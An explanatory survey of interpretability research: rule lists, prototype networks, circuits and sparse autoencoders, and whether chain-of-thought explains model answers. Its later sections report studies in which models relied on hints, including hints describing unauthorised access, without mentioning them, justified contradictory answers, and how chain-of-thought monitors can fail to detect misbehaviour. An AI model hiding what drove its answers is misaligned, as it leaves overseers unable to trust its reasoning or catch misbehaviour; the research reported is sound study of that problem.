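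*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) presents CORELS, an algorithm that finds a rule list and proves that no other list made from the same conditions has a lower score. The score is the share of training cases misclassified plus λ times the number of rules. With λ at 0.005 and 6,217 people in the training data, each extra rule has to correct about 31 mistakes to improve the score.

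For defendants in Broward County, Florida, a typical CORELS list predicts a new charge within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 or 22 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. CORELS never produced a list that used race, even when the researchers made it available, although age and earlier offences are correlated with race. Such a list may still affect racial groups differently, but everyone can read its rules and dispute them.

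### Comparing parts of a picture

Photographs need a different kind of interpretable model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network called ProtoPNet that identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with prototypes, which are parts of training pictures. It works as follows:

1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of seven by seven cells, each described by a row of numbers.
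2. The network measures the distance d between every cell and every prototype, with ten prototypes for each of 200 species. It converts each distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the highest score found anywhere in the picture.
4. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each species.

In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, ProtoPNet gave the head a similarity score of 6.499 against a prototype head and the wing a score of 4.392 against a prototype wing. These comparisons are faithful explanations because the network uses the scores to choose the species. They also show what the network compared each part of the bird with, while a heat map shows only which parts of the image the network used.

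### How much accuracy do interpretable models lose?

The table compares some of these models with alternatives. The medical results are AUC values. For stroke, AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had a stroke than to a random patient who didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Task | Interpretable model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| New charge within two years | CORELS, 66.5 per cent correct | COMPAS, 66.0 per cent |
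| Stroke | One rule list, 0.756 | Random forest, 0.774 |
| Death from pneumonia | Additive model with pairs, 0.858 | Boosting, 0.849 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | Additive model with pairs, 0.783 | Boosting, 0.784 |
| Bird species, cropped photographs | ProtoPNet, 79.2 per cent correct | Same type of network without prototypes, 82.3 per cent |

Neither recidivism model is very accurate, given that predicting "no" for everyone would be right 54 per cent of the time. The comparison shows that courts gain little or no accuracy from COMPAS's secret formula. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison doesn't test modern machine learning, but Rudin cites other studies in which standard and interpretable methods predicted recidivism about equally well.

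The rule list for stroke lost a little accuracy. Averaging over many lists raised the score to 0.775, but nobody can read the averaged model. The single list still clearly beat CHADS₂, a tool doctors already used, which scored 0.721.

The pneumonia figures don't include the neural networks of the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues write that these networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put them roughly level with the additive model.

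In identifying birds, adding prototypes raised accuracy by as much as 2.9 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 3.5, depending on the underlying network. Three ProtoPNets combined reached 84.8 per cent accuracy on cropped photographs, close to the best models. On whole photographs, a combination of three reached 80.8 per cent, compared with 86.5 for the best competing model.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest on predicting loan defaults. The instructions were to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. She reports no difference in performance between interpretable models and explained black boxes, but gives no figures.

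Most of this evidence comes from people who develop interpretable models, and Rudin co-wrote the papers on rule lists, CORELS and ProtoPNet. Other results are less favourable. In *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026), sparse models, which use only a few terms, did worse than a neural network. However, the sparse models showed which exposures interact. For example, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide together raised the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects.

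### Why a simple model often exists

Rudin explains the similar accuracies with the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. It contains every model that is almost as accurate as the best one:

R(ε) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε }

F is the family of models under consideration, f* is the best of them and ε is the extra error we are willing to accept. Suppose the bank's best model is wrong about 150 of 1,000 loans, and the bank accepts an extra percentage point of error. The set then contains every model in F that makes at most 160 mistakes. Many borrowers default because of events, such as an illness, that the bank can't predict from an application form. Even the best model can't avoid mistakes on these loans, so many different models do about as well. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to include a model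 simple enough to read.

This argument makes a simple model likely but doesn't prove that one exists, because even a set of millions of accurate models could contain only complicated networks. A simple model can also be accurate because the pattern it has to learn is simple. Letham and colleagues' method found all eight ways to get three in a row in noughts and crosses and classified every final board correctly, while a random forest reached 99 per cent. Neither reason applies to identifying birds in photographs, because experts can usually agree on the species and no short rule about pixels describes a woodpecker.

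Rudin welcomes a large Rashomon set because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. This has a drawback for the loan applicant, because two equally accurate models may disagree about him. His loan may then depend on a choice that the data can't determine.

Companies may also have little reason to look for a simple model. Building one can take considerable expertise, and a firm would struggle to charge courts to use three rules that anyone can copy.

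### Limits of readable models

*Stop comparing spells* describes a hypothetical hospital with two models for predicting cardiac arrest. One uses five measurements and catches 75 per cent of cases. The other uses hundreds and catches 85 per cent, but nobody can fully interpret it. One of the paper's answers is that such gaps often reflect too little investment in the simpler model. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites the opposite view, from Watson and others, that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average. The asthma case illustrates how a model can be more accurate on old records and still harm new patients. A clinical trial showing fewer deaths would be a much better reason to use the opaque model than ten extra percentage points on past data.

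Some models that count as interpretable are too large to read. Caruana and colleagues' model of hospital readmissions has 4,456 terms. They suggest sorting the terms by their effect on each patient's predicted risk, since usually fewer than 100 matter for any one patient. Sorting explains individual predictions well, but another dangerous pattern like the one for asthma could easily go unnoticed among the thousands of terms.

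Even a short list of rules can mislead a reader slightly. If a lender refuses anyone with more than one late payment, then anyone with debts above 45 per cent of income, an applicant with one late payment and debts of 50 per cent is refused under the second rule. He might conclude that both facts led to his refusal, but the lender would have refused him however many late payments he had. *No silver bullet* argues that explanations people read directly from a model can contain any number of such unnecessary conditions, and that software should remove them. Software can do this quickly and exactly for decision trees and lists, so Rudin's objection to unfaithful explanations doesn't apply.

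A more serious problem with prototypes is that a deep network still computes the distance between two patches, and people may not see the similarity it has found. A user who sees two blue wings can't tell whether the network matched them by colour or shape. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, therefore show several patches for each prototype, so that a user can notice, for example, that all of them are the same shade of blue. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) applies a separate explanation method to ProtoPNet's prototypes after training, which brings back the kind of explanation that ProtoPNet was designed to replace.

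By 2026, the two sides had moved closer together. In their position paper, Moshkovitz, Rudin and colleagues still prefer interpretable models where feasible, but they accept that language models and many other modern systems have no known interpretable-by-design form, so post-hoc methods are often the only option.

Some researchers have made parts of a language model interpretable. The Backpack, which a Stanford team published in 2023, gives each word several fixed vectors that tend to capture its different senses. It predicts the next word from a weighted sum of these vectors. People can inspect and edit the vectors, but an ordinary transformer still sets the weights.

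A bank could also use a language model only to extract late payments and debts from an applicant's documents, then apply a rule list to those figures to decide on the loan. A concept bottleneck model works similarly when it predicts arthritis from named features of an X-ray. The loan officer could check each extracted figure against the documents without knowing how the language model found it.

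## Why did research turn to the internal mechanisms of neural networks?

An engineer who has to predict how a language model will handle unfamiliar documents needs to know how the model works, though a loan officer who can check its output may not. Feature attribution shows which inputs mattered in one case. From 2020, a growing number of researchers instead studied what a network had learned to compute. They wrote mainly for each other and for people who build models, and very little for loan applicants.

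The study of neural networks' internal mechanisms is called mechanistic interpretability. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined the term in 2020, while at OpenAI, to distinguish this work from saliency maps. Researchers had begun to doubt those maps after tests such as randomising a network's weights. They had another reason to study the internals of large language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) observes that people still discover new abilities in a large model years after its training, including harmful ones. A list of the words behind one answer can't reveal such abilities before anyone has tried to use them.

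### From pictures of neurons to circuits

In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah and two co-authors described a way to find out what a unit in an image network responds to. They start from random noise, compute how each pixel affects the unit's activity, change the image slightly to raise that activity, and repeat. Looking for photographs that activate the unit is simpler, but if every wolf in the collection stands in snow, you can't tell from the photographs whether the unit detects wolves or snow. An image built from noise helps separate the two.

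Without limits, the procedure produces noisy patterns that strongly activate the unit but don't look like anything recognisable. Researchers therefore restrict it, for example by shifting the image slightly at random before each step. Some also use a second model that has learned what photographs look like. This makes the pictures much more realistic, but it also makes it unclear which details came from the network under study.

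A single picture can also mislead. For one unit, the procedure produced a picture of the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers generated several different pictures, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mostly responded to fur. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, went on to study how units work together in InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet. They made three claims, which they called speculative:

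- Networks are made of features, such as curves or floppy ears. Each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons, like the concept vectors in TCAV.
- The weights between features form circuits, which are small parts of the network that carry out an understandable computation.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for this.

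Their best-supported example is a family of neurons that detect curves. Each neuron fires for curves in one orientation. As a picture rotates, one neuron gradually stops firing and its neighbour in the family starts. This happens because a curve detector has positive weights from simpler detectors of similar orientation, arranged along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. The team then set all the weights by hand according to this description, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals, which is far stronger evidence for the description than a convincing picture would be.

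While some researchers were calling for benchmarks and others for user studies, Olah and colleagues suggested natural science as a model for testing claims about circuits. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. A claim about a circuit can be true even if it helps no user, but its scope is small, since most of the circuits they studied had fewer than a dozen features. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticise methods that promise to help someone, rather than work on model internals that aims at scientific understanding.

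### Taking a transformer apart

Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the same approach to language models. A transformer keeps a row of numbers for each token, which they call the residual stream. Each layer computes a result from this row and adds it to the row. The final row is therefore a sum whose terms researchers can study one at a time.

An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between tokens. What one head adds to the row for token i is

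Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ × W_O W_V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the row for token j, and Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j. W_V and W_O are trained weight matrices that determine what the head copies, while A determines where it copies from. The heat maps in the dispute over attention showed only A, so they left out what the head copies.

The team started with the simplest models. A transformer with no layers can use only the current token to predict the next one, for example predicting "Obama" after "Barack". With one attention layer, a head can also use an earlier token to adjust the prediction.

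Two layers make induction heads possible. Suppose a text mentions Zelda Okafor and later repeats "Zelda". A head in the first layer has already added to the row for "Okafor" the information that the previous token was "Zelda". At the second "Zelda", an induction head in the next layer uses that information to locate "Okafor" and makes it a more likely continuation. This explains part of how a model can pick up patterns from its prompt without further training.

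Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers, while GPT-3 has 96. They also left out the MLP layers, which are made of ordinary neurons and alternate with attention layers, because they had had much less success understanding them.

### A circuit in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for a complete circuit in GPT-2 small, a real language model with 144 attention heads. They gave it unfinished sentences in which one of two people hands something to the other. For example, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The average difference between the two scores was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

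To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers worked backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output with its output for a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply, the head mattered. They could also make the replacement only along the path to one later component, which showed whether a head affected the model's output directly or through other heads.

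The circuit they found has 26 heads of seven types:

| Type of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", finds the first one and records its position |
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | Uses that information to detect the repetition in another way |
| S-inhibition | Passes the signal on, so that the name movers avoid "John" |
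| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Copies "Mary" if the name movers are disabled |

Together these heads find the names, rule out the repeated one and output the other. Further experiments tested whether the signal that rules out "John" contains the name itself or only its position. When the researchers patched in signals from sentences with altered positions, the preference for the right name fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the names but kept the positions, the preference barely fell. The heads that detect the repetition therefore mainly pass on the position of the repeated name.

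Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, because setting outputs to zero had given noisy results. With only the circuit intact, the model kept 87 per cent of its preference for the right name.

That number was weak evidence, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well. But when the researchers disabled all the name movers in the full model, the preference fell by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads took over. A circuit can therefore reproduce a model's behaviour and still omit parts that the model would use in other conditions.

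So the researchers also required the circuit and the full model to respond alike when they disabled the same heads in both. The circuit passed when they chose heads at random or disabled one type at a time. It failed when they searched for the worst combination, which produced a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the full model, nearly as large as the original preference. They also didn't work out what the MLP layers do, although the model couldn't perform the task when they disabled every MLP layer after the first.

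The circuit led Wang and colleagues to predict correctly that repeating "Mary" would confuse the model, which appeared to rely on repetition. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7 to 23 per cent, while with an extra mention of "John" instead, the share was 0.4 per cent. They admitted that someone could have found this trick without the circuit.

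Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because earlier work had described the circuit, and reports that GPT-2 small was right on 79.7 per cent of the paper's prompts. This is probably lower than Wang and colleagues' 99.3 per cent because they compared only the two names, whereas the model can also predict some other word.

### More features than neurons

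Circuits are easiest to understand when each neuron responds to one feature, but many neurons respond to several. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons each respond to five features, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features.

Olah and colleagues found a clue to why a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The researchers called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so later layers can usually distinguish which one a neuron is responding to.

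*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in networks small enough to understand completely. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) sets out, the model squeezes a list of features x into a shorter row h and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Suppose there are three features but h has only two numbers. The network can give the features the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, then h is (1, 0). Multiplying by Wᵀ gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the network recovers the feature perfectly. If the first two features are both present, each with a value of 1, the network recovers 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is half of each. Superposition therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning few of them are present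 at once.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e), x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Now x is a row of activations from the model under study, and f is a much longer list of feature values. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. The first part of the loss penalises a poor reconstruction of x, and the second penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The columns of W_d have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making f tiny and W_d huge. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature most and try to name the feature.

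Unlike TCAV, this method doesn't require anyone to choose the concepts in advance. But it finds the features that make the loss small, and the model may use different ones. In the example with three directions, the first two features together give h = (0.5, 0.87), which has a length of 1. If they often occur together, the autoencoder can reduce the penalty from 2λ to λ by adding a combined feature in that direction, even though the original network has no such feature.

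### Features and graphs in Claude

Anthropic tried sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). The researchers extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons. Some of these features responded to DNA sequences, legal language or Hebrew text. People found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

In 2024, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the company applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to photographs of it. When the researchers set this feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. This showed that the feature affects what the model writes, which a list of texts that activate the feature could not show.

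The dictionaries were still far from complete. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest one never became active in the researchers' sample. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

A feature also doesn't show how the model arrives at an answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for that, called attribution graphs, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It works roughly as follows:

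1. Train a replacement for the MLP layers that produces nearly the same results from a small number of active features.
2. Run a prompt through the replacement, keeping the original model's attention weights and adding a correction for any remaining error.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and delete the weak links.
4. Group similar features by hand, then change them in the original model to test the graph.

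For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed features for Texas leading to "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model's answer depended at least partly on identifying the state first.

Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why a head attended to one word rather than another, which was a large part of the explanation for GPT-2 small.

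### The criticism of sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on an attempt to use sparse autoencoders for a practical task, recognising prompts with harmful intent. For comparison, they used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt missing from its training data. Classifiers that used a few autoencoder features did worse, especially on unfamiliar prompts. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

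The result matters because the probe is older and simpler and needs much less computation. But a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. DeepMind's team still thought sparse autoencoders could be useful for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for.

In December 2025, the same team argued that researchers should choose a concrete problem, measure progress on a task with a checkable result, and try simple methods such as prompting and probes before complicated ones. This approach, which the team called pragmatic interpretability, gives up on reverse-engineering a whole network, at least for now. It also brings the field closer to the position of Doshi-Velez and Kim, who wanted explanations tested on the task they were meant for.

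*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey and colleagues, January 2025) lists many of the difficulties. One of the most basic is that nobody knows the right way to divide a network into parts. Sparse autoencoders assume that features are directions and that few are active at once, and their reconstructions lose information. In 2024, when OpenAI ran GPT-4 on reconstructed activations, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The lost information may include what a safety team is looking for. Sharkey and colleagues also wanted better ways to check a proposed explanation, and more evidence that the methods help people monitor or control models.

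The assumption about directions has since weakened. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that with many more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. It also cites work showing that some meaningful features have a more complicated shape than a single direction, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. The paper argues that sparse methods can still find such structures, so the problem may lie more in treating each dictionary entry as a separate concept.

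### Two communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". The strictest covers only research that identifies causes inside a network, as Wang and colleagues did by intervening on attention heads. A looser meaning covers any study of a model's internals. The term can also refer to work by members of a particular community, or to all interpretability research, because so many researchers have adopted the label.

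The community developed separately from language researchers who were already studying similar questions by using probes, examining individual neurons and testing causes by intervention. Those researchers had published analyses of neural networks since at least 2016 and had held their own workshop, BlackBoxNLP, since 2018. ACL, the main conference on language processing, gave the subject its own track in 2020.

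The newcomers mostly came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. Many believed that advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding models could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing because they feared it would speed up dangerous advances. Many language researchers didn't know the newcomers existed.

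Money and jobs strengthened the new community. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, gave millions in grants. MATS, a training programme for research on AI safety, became a main way into the field. AI companies set much of the agenda, and Anthropic's 2023 results prompted a rush of papers on sparse autoencoders. Because the companies control access to their models, outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's experiments on Claude, but they can work on open models. EleutherAI, a research group, released sparse autoencoders for every layer of Llama 3 8B.

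When the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences, language researchers complained that the new work was rediscovering old results. For example, a popular guide to the field credited activation patching, the technique behind path patching, to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Language researchers had used sparse codes to interpret word representations since 2018. They had also learned that some probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, much as some saliency maps had barely changed when the weights were random.

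Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older community, and Wiegreffe co-wrote one of the papers in the dispute over attention. Some of their evidence for the quarrel comes from social media posts. But they also acknowledge that circuits were new in computer vision, where saliency maps dominated, and that the newcomers' work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies by explaining how two heads interact. They write that the newcomers' papers on attention more often check their results by intervention.

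Research on internal mechanisms was at first separate from saliency methods, but the two now share the use of gradients. Researchers use gradients to estimate which internal components matter, because path patching requires separate model runs for every component.

Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that people concerned about AI risk might turn away from mechanistic interpretability and take some of its funding with them. DeepMind's change of direction was much milder. The team gave up some methods and goals but kept studying models' internals.

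### Why the field looks both small and large

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" and found nine publications for 2023 and 23 for 2024. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined papers from only three conferences over roughly the same two years, but the share on this subject works out to about 117 papers.

A search for the exact phrase misses work published only online, such as the main Anthropic reports on Claude, and papers that study a model's internals without using the term. Language researchers, for example, developed probing long before anyone called it mechanistic. Moshkovitz and colleagues classified each paper by its subject, so they could also count papers that don't use the term.

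Looser searches also return irrelevant papers, because "mechanistic" is a common word in medicine, biology and physics, where it describes explanations of how a disease or a physical process works. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found that most of the results in PubMed, a medical database, were unrelated to the inner workings of neural networks. They added "machine learning" to their main search to exclude such papers, but this can also exclude relevant ones.

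The conference figure is also uncertain, partly because the label "mechanistic interpretability" has become fashionable. Researchers might have described a paper on probes as an analysis of linguistic structure in 2018 and as mechanistic interpretability in 2024, so some of the field's apparent growth is due to relabelling.

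## Can a language model explain its own answers?

Identifying the circuits inside a network takes specialists a lot of work. A user could instead ask a language model for its reasons. Researchers were training networks to write explanations years before ChatGPT, and those early systems show why such explanations are hard to trust.

### Training a network to write reasons

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) added a text generator to a network that identified 200 species of North American birds. The generator received the network's image features and predicted species, then wrote a reason for the prediction. For example, it wrote that a bird was a Kentucky warbler because it was yellow with a black cheek patch and a black crown. DARPA suggested a similar design in its call for proposals later in 2016.

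Training rewarded sentences that resembled people's descriptions of the same photograph, and sentences from which a separate program could identify the species. Neither reward depended on how the network had reached its classification. Hendricks and colleagues said that their system produced justifications, which explain why the visible evidence fits the output, rather than introspective explanations, which explain how a model reaches its output. They chose justification because they thought it more useful to non-experts.

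Two experienced bird-watchers ranked the sentences from five versions of the system. The full version came first with an average rank of 2.78, only slightly better than the 3 expected by chance. The researchers also gave the generator wrong species names. When they labelled a cliff swallow as a painted bunting, a very colourful bird, the sentence mentioned colours that were not in the photograph. The generator was partly describing what is typical of the named species, so it could produce a plausible justification for a mistake.

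Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, collected human reasons on a much larger scale, using a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One pair describes an adult holding a stick and an adult walking away empty-handed. A worker explained that this was a contradiction because holding a stick requires hands.

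The team then compared two designs. In the first, a network chose a label and then wrote a reason for it. It labelled 84.0 per cent of pairs correctly, but when the researchers checked a sample of its correct labels, only 34.7 per cent of the reasons were right. In the second design, one network wrote a reason and another chose the label from that reason alone. The best version labelled 81.7 per cent of pairs correctly, and 64.3 per cent of the reasons checked were right. The written reason did determine the label in this design, though it didn't show why the network that wrote the reason had produced it.

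*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses generators trained on human explanations as an example of systems whose explanations are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. A generator trained on the bank's old refusal letters could easily learn to write the false letter about late payments.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because they would need to know how the model works, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. They added that an explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful. They imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with highlighted words, although the highlights wouldn't show what the model had used. Since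 no explanation of a complex model is likely to be perfectly faithful, they wanted researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

### Reasoning written before the answer

In 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that language models solve many problems better if they first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. Companies have since trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought without being asked.

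A chain of thought looked like a ready-made explanation because it is in words and comes before the answer. A language model generates each token from the text so far, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But the model still has access to the question, and its activations may already make one answer more likely before it writes the first step. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way to make models interpretable. Among medical papers, it was 16 of 42.

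In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether changing a model's written reasoning changes its answer. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. One question asked what percentage of a population own at least four televisions, if 30 per cent own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2 per cent. The researchers changed the 24 to 20 in the model's reasoning and let it continue. The model calculated 6 per cent, which was not an option, and chose 4.67 per cent, so its answer depended on the written steps.

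They also cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model to answer at that point. The dependence score in the table is 0 if cutting the reasoning never changes the answer, and it rises as more answers change.

| Questions | Dependence score | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28 per cent | 43 per cent |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42 per cent | 43 per cent |
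| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 71 per cent | 66 per cent |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96 per cent | 96 per cent |

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 per cent of the time on the algebra questions, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of science questions. Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer might still describe the model's computation correctly, but there is little reason to expect it to. On the logic questions, the reasoning changed many answers but hardly improved the score, so a change in accuracy is a poor guide to how much the answers depend on the reasoning.

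Two further tests checked whether the reasoning improved accuracy for some reason other than its meaning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit did not come from extra computation alone. Rewording the reasoning hardly changed accuracy, so the benefit did not come from information hidden in the exact phrasing.

Larger models depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, writing out the reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, models depended on the reasoning less as they grew and as the sums became easier. Lanham and colleagues concluded that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model. They acknowledged that they had no independent record of the model's actual reasoning to compare with what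 it wrote.

Researchers have tried to make a model's answers depend more on its stated reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) split questions into smaller ones, and the model then changed its answer much more often when the researchers corrupted the reasoning. Lyu and colleagues had a model write a program, which a computer ran to get the answer. The program is a faithful account of the calculation, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote it.

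### Hints that go unmentioned

Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested chain of thought by comparing prompts that differed in one biasing feature, such as worked examples in which the right option was always A. The model's answers shifted towards the bias, but its reasoning gave other grounds and did not mention the bias. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that biasing models towards wrong answers significantly lowered their accuracy, and that the models often justified those answers.

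In April 2025, Anthropic published a similar test of two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The researchers added a hint to each question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor had indicated a certain answer. In cases where the model used the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. Claude mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent. For a group of more worrying hints, including one that described unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. The chains that omitted the hint were longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

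Anthropic then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, rewarding only correct results. The share of hints that Claude mentioned rose at first, but levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so in over 99 per cent of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time.

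These exact percentages are uncertain. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the hint test and found a much higher rate for R1. The result depends partly on which language model judges whether a chain of thought mentions and relies on the hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study of 12 open-weight models with rates ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

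*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found contradictions without using artificial hints. When asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes answered yes to both and wrote a coherent argument for each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 16.3 per cent of question pairs unfaithfully, ChatGPT-4o 7.0 per cent and DeepSeek R1 5.3 per cent.

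### Does written reasoning have to be complete?

Miller had pointed out that people's explanations are incomplete too. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, used a more practical standard in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It asked whether a chain of thought contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, and its experiments suggested that the chain of thought might. METR suggests treating the text as a scratchpad that helps a model with memory and planning, rather than as an account of its reasoning.

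This distinction matters because a model can copy an answer from a hint without writing out any reasoning. Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were too easy to require written reasoning. Emmons and colleagues therefore tested hints that a model could use only after several steps of work. Models seldom used these hints without writing out the work. If a bank's model has to add up twelve months of debts in writing, an inspector can check the sum, even if the text doesn't mention that the applicant's postcode also counted against him.

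*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that failing to mention a hint doesn't by itself make a model's reasoning unfaithful. An incomplete account can still be accurate about the steps it includes. But an account that omits the deciding factor doesn't explain why an applicant was refused.

Written reasoning is not always reliable on hard problems either. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases where a model needed written reasoning to reach its answer, but the text did not reveal key factors behind that answer. The paper does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

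### Measurements and self-reports in 2026

Much of the newer work measures monitorability, meaning how well a reader can detect something specific, such as misbehaviour, from a model's chain of thought. The reader is usually another language model. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the score

monitorability = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the reader flags, and specificity is the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. The score is the product of the two, so a reader that flags 80 per cent of real cases and does not flag 90 per cent of innocent ones scores 0.72. A reader that flags everything scores zero because its specificity is zero.

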